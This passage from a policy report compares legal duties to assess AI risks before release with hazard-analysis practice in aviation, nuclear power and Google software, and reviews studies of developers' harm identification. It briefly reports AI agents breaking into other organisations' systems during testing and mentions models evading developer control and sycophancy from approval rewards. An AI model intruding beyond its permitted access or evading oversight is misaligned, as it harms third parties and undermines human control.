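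The timing rules are more detailed than in any other text here. A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, so CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as one for major deployment decisions. The company must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, such as a certain amount of training compute. These tests could catch a problem during training, but they still require a partly trained model.

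Some of the required documents cover future development. In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. In each model report, it must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and what new safeguards it intends to add. The Code also requires research that can be done without a model, and suggests literature reviews, forecasts, studies of past incidents and interviews with vulnerable groups. A company could do all of this before training, but it could also wait until afterwards, because the Code only requires the full assessment to be finished by release.

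The first framework may be due sooner. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. It may learn this before training ends, because it has to plan its computing in advance. It must then approve its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release. A company preparing its first framework could therefore have to submit it to the AI Office while the model is still training, though it would already have chosen the data and architecture.

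The Code has stronger requirements for later changes. A company must update its report if its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, for example because of further post-training, new tools or a change in how people use the model. If the company itself made the change, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. For the chat assistant, a new reward signal would trigger this duty if it materially undermined the case that the systemic risks were acceptable, so a signal that only made the model more flattering might not trigger it.

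If the risks are unacceptable, the company must not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. The company sets the criteria for deciding whether risks are acceptable, but it must justify them and include a safety margin. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except for anything national security laws require the company to withhold.

The effectiveness of that check depends on the AI Office. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the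 AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall" models, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The first enforcement test of the EU AI Act concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the case on 14 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) added that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still questioning the two companies. Anthropic's incidents happened during testing, so if the Commission can act on harm from testing, companies have more reason to assess risks well before launch.

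### Duties that a new feature triggers

Laws on online platforms also cover risky additions to services that people already use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks once a year, and also before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, the protection of children and people's mental well-being. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover.

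The UK's Online Safety Act requires a service to carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to its design or operation. The assessment must address the impact of the proposed change, so a team could do it from a design document. It covers illegal content and, for services that children are likely to use, content harmful to them. Ofcom recommends a four-step method. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

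Both duties applied to Grok because X had built the chatbot into a social network. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content with each other could fall outside the UK law as Parliament passed it in 2023. A company also has to judge whether a feature is risky enough to need an assessment, and that judgment itself requires some assessment. A company that never considers what a new image tool could produce may conclude that the tool needs no review.

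Data protection law goes further for some features. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to build in privacy safeguards from the time it decides how to process personal data, and to assess the impact before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assistant's memory, which could hold notes on the health of millions of people, would almost certainly need this assessment. The approval reward probably would not need one for its main danger, flattering replies, because they can do harm without revealing anything private.

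### California's two laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

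SB 53 requires companies to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The decision about internal use can come well before release, but it still comes after training. The law doesn't prescribe an assessment method. Companies must publish summaries of their assessments with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company is in a better legal position if it publishes a weak framework and follows it than if it publishes a strong framework and violates it.

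SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, covers the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must document a "comprehensive risk assessment" before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

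A chatbot can count as a companion even if its maker never intended it as one. The definition depends on whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots that remember past interactions. Adding long-term memory to the imaginary assistant could by itself bring it under the law.

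The required contents are narrower than the word "comprehensive" suggests. According to the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), the operator must summarise the results of its evaluations of each harm and describe its method. If it used only publicly available benchmarks, it must justify not doing more, a sensible requirement that the other laws lack. But these evaluations usually require a working product, so an operator could satisfy this law with a good report on pre-deployment tests.

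Earlier drafts would have required more of the thinking that a team can do before it builds anything. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a version that covered the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups and the known vulnerabilities of children. Lawmakers removed those items. They also considered a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of these harms to minors, but the final law does not include it.

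Adam's Law affects design more through its other rules. Operators must turn off persistent memory for children by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, and only a parent can turn it on. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery", encouraging a child to rely on it emotionally, or discouraging breaks. An operator that expects to be held responsible for flattery has good reason to examine an approval reward before training on it, although the law does not require this.

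Independent audits begin by 2029 for existing products and then take place every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost an operator $500 million. Families can sue if a child suffers harm because the operator broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful outputs, but they can't sue over a skipped risk assessment.

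### The texts compared

| Text | When assessment must begin | Categories | Method | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Before the decision to design (voluntary) | Effects on people and society; 12 risks for generative AI | Free choice | Nobody | Advice to stop if risk is unacceptable |
| Berkeley guide | Before each major go/no-go decision (voluntary) | List of priority risks | Several suggestions | Nobody | Advice not to proceed |
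| ISO 31000, 23894 and 42005 | The organisation decides (voluntary) | Broad; 42005 covers people and society | General process | Nobody | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | During design (guidance for standards writers) | Harm to people, property or the environment | Repeated cycle; safe design first | Nobody directly | Reduce the risk until tolerable |
| Campos and colleagues | Mostly before the final training run (proposal) | Known risks and a search for new ones | Risk models and paired indicators | Internal and outside reviewers | Add safeguards or stop |
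| AI Act, Article 9 | During development, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Required steps, no set technique | The provider, sometimes an outside body; regulators | Redesign; no sale until risk is acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Light tests at chosen points; full assessment before release | Four set risks and a wider search | "State of the art" | AI Office | No release; fines or recall |
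| Digital Services Act | Yearly and before critical features | Four groups of systemic risk | Free choice | Auditors and Commission | Mitigation; fines |
| Online Safety Act | Before significant changes | Illegal content and harm to children | Ofcom guidance | Ofcom | Mitigation; fines |
| SB 53 | Before release or extensive internal use | Catastrophes | The company's own framework | Attorney General | The company's framework applies; fines for breaking it |
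| Adam's Law | Before release or substantial modification | Four harms to children | The operator must describe its own | Auditors and Attorney General | Reasonable mitigation; fines |

The earliest starting points mostly belong to texts that nobody enforces. Article 9 is the main exception, and it does not yet apply.

Researchers at MIT found a similar emphasis in AGORA, a much larger database of AI governance documents. They used an LLM to classify each document by the stages of an AI system's life it covered, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The documents mentioned risks most often in connection with deployment and operation. The researchers call this a "post-hoc framing" and recommend paying more attention to risks during data collection and processing.

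The study counts mentions of risk rather than duties. A law may describe harms that occur during use but require a company to prevent them during design, as Article 9 does. An LLM may also misclassify documents. The finding supports the comparison in the table but could not establish it alone.

### Steps that no law requires

No law in the table requires the developer of a general chat assistant to finish a risk assessment before the main training run. A company could start the assessment on the day training ended and still meet the deadlines for release.

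Several of the nine steps are also missing or weak. None of the laws requires a company to ask the people affected what they could lose and rank the answers. The laws do not require the company to justify each risk category it leaves out, although the Code makes companies compile a broad list. They also do not require an analysis of the company's own controls, such as whether the training team would learn that its reward signal was harming people. The Code's scenarios could include this analysis, but only for systemic risks.

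Another gap is that the Code requires a company to describe its safeguards and how it decided to proceed, but not the safer designs it rejected. Regulators might receive a full account of the assistant's flattery filter without learning that the team could have left out the approval reward. Article 9 ranks design above other remedies for high-risk systems, and Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the alternatives.

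The Code only partly covers limits on risk. It requires acceptance criteria with measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks, and for other systemic risks where tiers are suitable. But it bases the tiers on a model's capabilities, and no regulator sets a maximum rate of harm comparable to the limits for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Code better covers who makes decisions. Companies can meet its rules on responsibility partly by giving an executive who does not run research or product development the job of supporting and monitoring risk management. This role is close to that of the independent head of safety in the eighth step, but the executive need not have the power to stop a launch.

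Laws are strongest on the ninth step, repeating the assessment. The Code, the two platform laws and Adam's Law all require further assessment after certain changes. This is valuable for a product that changes every few months, but the requirements apply only to changes that are large enough. Under Adam's Law, for example, a modification must materially change the chatbot's functionality or performance. Adding memory clearly would, but an operator might not think that a new reward signal did until users noticed the chatbot flattering them.

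### Industry's objections and the replies

Business groups opposed several of these duties in California. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter about the March draft, five trade associations argued that the bill seemed to ask companies to foresee and prevent "all future harms". This was overstated, since the enacted text concerns reasonably foreseeable risks and asks for measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. The associations correctly added that nobody can supply data from actual use before a chatbot launches, and the final law does not require such data.

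In their letter, the associations said that companies "routinely conduct internal risk assessments" using flexible methods, but they gave no examples and did not say whether the assessments take place before or after the main design choices. Their statement therefore doesn't establish that critics are wrong to say there is no early analysis. If a company already does an assessment, documenting it should be fairly cheap. Adam's Law allows an operator to use an assessment prepared for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar, and to cover comparable chatbots together.

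A better objection is that legal duties could make assessments less honest. Staff may hesitate to write "this reward could harm suicidal users" if a plaintiff's lawyer might read it in court. The final law partly addresses this. Operators publish only a high-level safety policy and a summary of the audit, and the Attorney General must keep any full audit report confidential. But the law does not protect the risk assessment from use in a lawsuit, so companies still have an incentive to write vague assessments, and auditors would need enough skill to recognize them.

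The Chamber also called third-party audits costly and generally ineffective, citing companies that had spent millions of dollars on audits under European law. It gave no evidence that those audits had failed to improve safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that a capable outsider can find weaknesses that a company's public report does not show. Cost is a more serious concern for small companies, as the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told lawmakers. The lawmakers cut the audits from once a year to once every two years and added the exemption until 2032.

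TechNet, another industry group, objected that fixed rules such as a two-hour daily limit replace the operator's own risk assessment, which the bill uses elsewhere to fit safeguards to each product. A limit that suits a companion app may make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, replied in effect that strict defaults help parents who cannot keep up with every new control. It also called sycophancy "a curated design choice". If that is right, a time limit reduces a child's exposure to flattery but does not change the reward that produced it, which is a reason to require both the limit and an assessment of the reward.

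Some objections improved the bill. Industry groups had complained that its definition of "excessively sycophantic" was subjective, and lawmakers replaced the term with a ban on excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". The new wording still requires judgement but is easier to apply to a transcript. Lawmakers also repealed the overlapping rules for minors in an earlier chatbot law, which TechNet had said would confuse operators. The final version passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

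## What other industries show about early hazard analysis

Whether laws should require early risk assessment depends partly on whether it works. Decades of experience with it in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries suggest that many accidents begin in design and that analysts can find serious design flaws on paper. There is much less evidence on how many accidents early analysis has prevented. The popular claim that late fixes cost up to a hundred times more than early ones rests largely on data that nobody can check.

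### Accidents that begin in design

In the 1990s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied incidents caused by failures in control systems, the electronics and software that run industrial machinery. The second edition of the resulting booklet, *Out of control* (2003), kept the 1995 analysis unchanged because the lessons still applied. HSE assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, 44% were caused by an inadequate specification of what the system must do. Changes after the system entered service caused another 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

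About three-fifths of the failures were therefore built in before anyone used the equipment. Specification errors are hard to catch by testing, because testers usually check a system against its specification. If the specification omits what a factory press should do when power returns after a cut, testers are unlikely to check it. The failures that followed later changes resemble OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

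The 44% figure comes from a small sample, 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had picked the incidents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, so it may have favoured incidents with a clear lesson.

Construction provides similar evidence. In 2005 the safety researcher Michael Behm published a review of 224 investigation reports on deaths in the American industry, and linked 42% of the deaths to design. He counted a death if a permanent feature of the structure had contributed to it, or if a different design could have reduced the danger. For example, a parapet high enough to serve as a guardrail protects the people who finish the roof and those who later repair it. His criterion is generous, because a designer could nearly always have done something differently.

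Studies that start from accidents can show where the causes lie, but not whether an early analysis would have found them. These studies are prone to hindsight bias and leave out the badly specified machines that never hurt anyone.

### Trials on aircraft and at Google

A fairer test is to have analysts examine a system without telling them what has gone wrong with it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes such a test, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety process. They did not see what had happened to those systems in service until afterwards.

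One system examined in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. Shutting down the engine is useful when a pilot abandons a take-off but could be catastrophic in the air. Experts found several flaws that could make the software shut down both engines. In one case, three systems would interact badly if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual, even if no part had failed.

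Flaws that exactly matched those the experts found had already stopped aircraft engines in two incidents, vanHoudt and Thomas report. In 2016, the software caused both engines of an aircraft to flame out, though the only result was a delay. In 2018, another aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew could not restart either engine. Maintenance staff could not locate the problem because nothing was broken. The 2018 design had also violated a regulation without anyone noticing.

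This is the best evidence here from any industry that a structured analysis can find dangerous flaws that ordinary reviews miss. But it comes from people with a stake in the method. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The experts also did not work through a full certification project. To judge the method, a regulator would also need to know how many of the flaws it found were real, and what a second team could have found using the standard methods with the same extra time.

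The experts' opinions are weaker evidence than their findings. All of them said STPA could identify interactions that current methods overlook. 69% said it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 6% said it would not and 25% did not answer. The causes of the two 737 MAX crashes were well known by then, so it was easy to believe that a favoured method would have found them.

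Google has tried STPA on software, which is more like an LLM than a jet engine is. Mylius reports that two part-time engineers found defects in a five-month pilot on service reliability, and that Google concluded that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for so little work, but it is Google's own judgement, made in hindsight and without a comparison group.

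Google engineers described one such failure in an article for USENIX, an association for people who work on computer systems. A Google program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota smaller than the service needed. As a precaution, the program waited several weeks before making the cut, but nobody had arranged for it to alert a human. The cut caused a significant outage.

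Engineers had put much more effort into the program's calculations than into the information it received. Google has repeatedly found this imbalance. The imaginary chat assistant's training team, which sees only ratings, has the same problem.

Hazard analysis can also come before an incident. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a system that copies road closures to Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list, not with the map. If a closure failed to reach the map, the system would treat it as already there and never resend it, so the road would stay marked as open. Google's engineers found and fixed the flaw before it caused an incident. They estimated that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours and that a late fix would take months, but this comparison leaves out the time spent on the early fix.

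Google says its STPA analyses take "engineer-weeks" each and have found hundreds of scenarios, but nobody can say how many of these would have led to an outage. The method has also been slow to spread. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and that most of those who did never tried STPA on their own systems.

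MIT's *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026), a rare conference talk about a failed project, describes an audit of a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to an information system where mistakes would be serious. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results. The audit happened partly by chance and partly because an influential insider understood the method, so other projects may have gone wrong without anyone checking.

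Companies can also have reasons to hide successful analyses. The experts in the FAA's project warned that a company has little incentive to tell regulators about a danger that only a new method has revealed, because doing so could delay approval. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often early analysis succeeds.

### Do late fixes cost more?

Advocates of early analysis often also argue that it saves money. Mylius writes that the cost of fixing defects rises exponentially as development goes on, and Klein and colleagues show a similar curve, which they call a "coarse characterization". In one well-known version, an error that costs one unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

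*Rubric*, a set of notes on claims about software engineering, traces those ratios to 1981 course notes credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit searched for the institute's supposed study and concluded that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme. *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), the Computer Things newsletter that relays his finding, adds that the chart people cite from the study is, as far as anyone knows, made up.

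Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, tested the claim that errors take longer to fix when the fix is delayed, using 47,376 defects logged in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They compared how long developers took to fix an error soon after making it with how long they took in later stages. A typical design error took 11 minutes to fix at design review and 13 in system testing. For errors in requirements, the figures were 13 and 24 minutes, but fix times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The largest significant increase was threefold, for planning errors that developers fixed while testing individual parts of the program.

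Menzies and colleagues claim only that these results rule out a universal law. The results do not show that late fixes take little effort. Half of the projects lasted about two months or less, and the typical team had six people. The data stop before release, when the traditional ratios are highest, and don't account for the severity of defects. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Every team also followed a disciplined process meant to remove risks early, which may have reduced the effort that later fixes took. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed that process.

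The evidence that late fixes cost far more comes mostly from bigger projects. Engineers at Toshiba reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 times as much as fixing it early, and engineers at IBM reported 117 times, but neither group provided the underlying data. In NASA figures for some non-critical defects, the time needed for a fix rose only from 1.2 hours to 1.5. Computer Things tentatively concludes that design errors cost more, since bugs caused by features interacting are among the slowest to fix. That seems plausible, and it is a much more modest claim than the one in the famous chart.

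ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that looking for defects early takes effort too. People who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try the finished software. Suppose an analysis takes 30 hours, and each flaw it finds takes an hour to fix immediately. If a late fix takes three hours, the analysis has to find 15 flaws to save as much time as it took, but if a late fix takes 100 hours, one flaw is enough.

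For an LLM, the multiplier depends on the decision, since changing the architecture late costs far more than adding a filter late. OpenAI quickly withdrew its sycophantic model, but that did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. Preventing that kind of harm is a better reason for early analysis than a cost ratio from 1981.

### How aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits

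Aviation regulators do not leave it to manufacturers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to each way in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. They derived it from the accident record. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

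(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but the rest came from decades of flying.

Aircraft engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often a whole system would fail, because no manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Suppose an aircraft has three pumps and needs only one. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion.

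The calculation relies heavily on the pumps failing independently. If a fault in shared software disables all three once every million hours, the failure rate is a thousand times the limit, however reliable each pump is. The engine shutdowns of 2016 and 2018 illustrate the problem, since a second engine does not protect against a flaw that stops both. Aviation regulators do not normally accept a failure rate for software. Instead, they require stricter development and checking when the effects of a failure would be worse.

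Nuclear engineers make similar calculations. They start with an event that could lead to an accident and multiply its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, and there is a 1-in-500 chance that its emergency generators all fail to start. It will lose all power about once every 10,000 years, unless it has another backup. The engineers then work out how often this would release radiation and cause deaths, and they can compare the results with the regulator's limits. Operators test their generators regularly and pool the results across many plants, so the 1-in-500 figure can come from real starts and failures.

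### What carries over to language models

An LLM developer could have more data than an aircraft maker on common harms, but it has almost none on catastrophes. The imaginary assistant would have 100 million weekly users, so even a one-in-a-million fault would show up in conversations soon after launch, provided someone could recognise it. Before launch, 3,000 test conversations without a harmful reply would give the developer 95% confidence that the rate of harmful replies was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below about one in a million would take 3 million conversations, which might be possible with automated testing.

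That calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. An airliner has certified limits on its speed, altitude and weight, and trained pilots who stay within them. People can ask a general assistant about anything, over any number of conversations. The record also goes out of date. Airlines fly the same design for decades, but a company may replace a chatbot's model several times a year, and the new one may fail in different ways.

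Failure rates are harder to estimate for a language model than for a pump, because malicious users deliberately try to cause harmful failures. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, a determined user will search for that prompt and may publish it, as people did with ways around Grok's restrictions. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem with saboteurs, so they specify the kind of attack a plant must withstand instead of relying on an estimate of how often attacks will happen. AI developers could do the same.

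Adding safeguards may help less than it appears to. Three filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful replies would together miss one in a billion if their failures were independent. But if all three are versions of the same model, wording that gets past one will probably get past the others.

Defenders of STPA reply that their method does not need failure rates, because analysts use it to find how a loss could happen, not how often. The experts in the FAA's project considered this an advantage for technologies too new to have a reliable failure record, such as electric aircraft that take off vertically. Mylius extends the argument to frontier AI. Google's experience supports the argument, since its engineers found the road-closure flaw without estimating how often anything would fail.

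The reply is convincing about finding hazards, but a developer still needs numbers to decide whether a product's risk is within the limit. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that regulators have yet to define how far STPA can satisfy their existing requirements.

LLMs also differ from the software that Google analysed. Holthaus describes STPA as narrowing the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, which an engineer can then read and correct. A model's tendency to flatter people is not written in any line of code, and although an analyst can trace that hazard to the approval reward, they cannot tell from the training code how strongly the model will respond to that reward.

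Lessons from other industries should therefore apply best to the ordinary software and working practices around a model, such as a memory store, a filter or the test environment that Anthropic and its contractor left connected to the internet. A developer can use hazard analysis to identify concerns about the model's own behaviour, but needs experiments to find out whether they are justified.

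## What studies of developers and hazard-analysis methods show

The experts who found flaws in aircraft engine software had learned STPA first. Most people who build AI products have no such training, so the value of hazard analysis to them depends on how much a structured method adds to what they would notice anyway. Without help, developers write mostly about bias and technical faults. Small trials suggest that structured prompts and vivid examples lead people to name more harms, and sometimes more kinds of harm. There is hardly any evidence on whether they then build safer products.

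### What developers write down unaided

Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, is one of the largest public sources of developers' warnings about their own models. Each model can have a model card, which has space to describe its risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024.

They searched for words such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse" and found 64,116 cards with a section on risk. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all those searched, contained real information about risks, and many developers had copied theirs from another card. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, then removed duplicates, partly by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

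They also compared the developers' warnings with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
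| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |

The biggest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. One warning about a text-to-video model was that it "outputs realistic faces", which is an ability rather than a harm. A hazard analysis would have required the developer to ask who might use such faces, and against whom.

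Developers hardly mention overreliance, one of the main dangers of giving a chat assistant a memory and training it on users' approval. Overreliance is also rare among the incidents, though such gradual harms seldom make the news. Academic researchers pay it more attention, and it makes up 7% of the risks in a repository compiled at MIT. Misinformation makes up 6% of those risks, and researchers neglect it even more than developers do.

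The percentages are only a rough guide to what developers overlook. Developers write model cards for potential users, and few would mention that their model is useful for scams. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, so many are unrelated to the models on Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues also counted a copied warning each time it appeared, which gives extra weight to the cards that people copy most.

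The more reliable finding is that few developers wrote a risk section at all. The share of model cards with one fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, while the number of cards grew fourteenfold. Many of these developers are individuals sharing small models, so the figures are not evidence about the internal records of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why hazard analysis is rare

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Those at four of the companies said their employer had a formal ethics review team or programme. They typically began by mapping the harms a system could cause, through brainstorming, reading or set questions.

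This is among the best evidence that some technology companies do early analysis. It also suggests that they do it unsystematically, because the interviewees had no common definition of risk and chose their methods case by case. The study does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell whether they include today's leading AI developers.

The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each. Most interviewees liked the structure, and many wanted to use such methods earlier in development. But they doubted that their companies would adopt them. Product teams got credit for launching features, some reviews were optional, and the people who found a problem often lacked the power to have it fixed. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

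Some obstacles were technical. Interviewees asked how either method could work for a language model with no fixed use, and one scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. A developer can partly avoid this problem by analysing a product instead of the model alone. For example, the imaginary chat assistant has known features and a foreseeable range of users, even though nobody can list everything its model might do.

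Rismani and colleagues collected only first impressions. The interviewees talked through how they would apply each method to a system they had already assessed, but they had about ten minutes per method and no expertise in safety engineering. As specialists in responsible AI, they were also probably more sympathetic to the methods than the engineers who would have to do much of the work. In eight earlier interviews, Martelaro and others had found similar obstacles, including weak incentives and the pace of the industry.

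For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues sat in on about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) The organisation's governance team provided templates, workflows and training, but most data scientists ignored them. One filled in the template section on data sources, which she needed for her own work, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

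A template filled in afterwards can look just like a design-stage assessment, so an outside reviewer needs to see dated versions.

### Trials of tools that suggest harms

Researchers have built several tools to make this work easier. An early one, AHA! (2023), used language models to write examples of how a planned AI system might harm different people. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom experiment in which each team filled in one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. It concludes that such forms could help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

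*Farsight* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts for language models. The tool, also called Farsight, shows developers news of related incidents and has a language model suggest uses, the people affected and possible harms. The researchers compared it with a written guide that combined Microsoft's method for anticipating harms with a list of 20 harm categories.

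Fourteen people used both Farsight and the guide, on different applications, and listed about four more harms with Farsight. The difference was about one and a half times the typical spread (Cohen's d = 1.57), where anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But Farsight had suggested many of these harms, and participants only had to select the ones they agreed with.

Participants also did tasks without help before and after using a tool, which allowed a fairer comparison. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, while those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer. More people also began by thinking about who would use the product, whereas most had previously started with technical faults. This suggests that developers can learn to look beyond the technical faults that dominate model cards, at least within an hour-long session.

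The trial cannot show whether the extra harms mattered. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that the quality of the harms "remains consistent", but with ratings this noisy they could easily have missed a real difference.

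A trial of a tool called AI LEGO came closer to the design stage, because participants worked on plans for systems that nobody had built (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Six AI developers wrote the plans, and 12 product managers and designers looked for harmful design choices in them. The tool divides a plan into eight stages of development, with a checklist for each, and uses a language model to play people the system might affect. For comparison, participants used Google Docs with Microsoft's method.

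Reviewers found an average of 1.9 harmful choices with Google Docs, 3.7 with a checklist-only version of AI LEGO, and 5.6 with the full version. The published test statistic implies that the choice of tool explains about 60% of the variation in individual reviewers' counts, which is a large effect. Two authors, who did not know which tool had been used to find each harm, rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely to occur but no more severe.

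Part of the improvement may have come from clearer plans. The developers had used AI LEGO to write the plans that reviewers examined with it, and several reviewers complained of jargon and poor structure in the Google Docs versions. If clearer plans helped, a company could get some of the benefit just by improving how its engineers write them, since a product manager or clinician can hardly object to a reward signal if the plan does not explain what the signal rewards.

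People who volunteer for studies of responsible AI may already care about the subject. To reach people who do not, Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as being about machine learning evaluation in general and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. The final analysis covered 29 people, still including a few enthusiasts. They looked for harms in their own projects, in one task without help and in a second after reading two stories written by a language model.

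Some participants got plain stories, and others got stories designed to be vivid, severe and surprising. In one of the vivid stories, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours.

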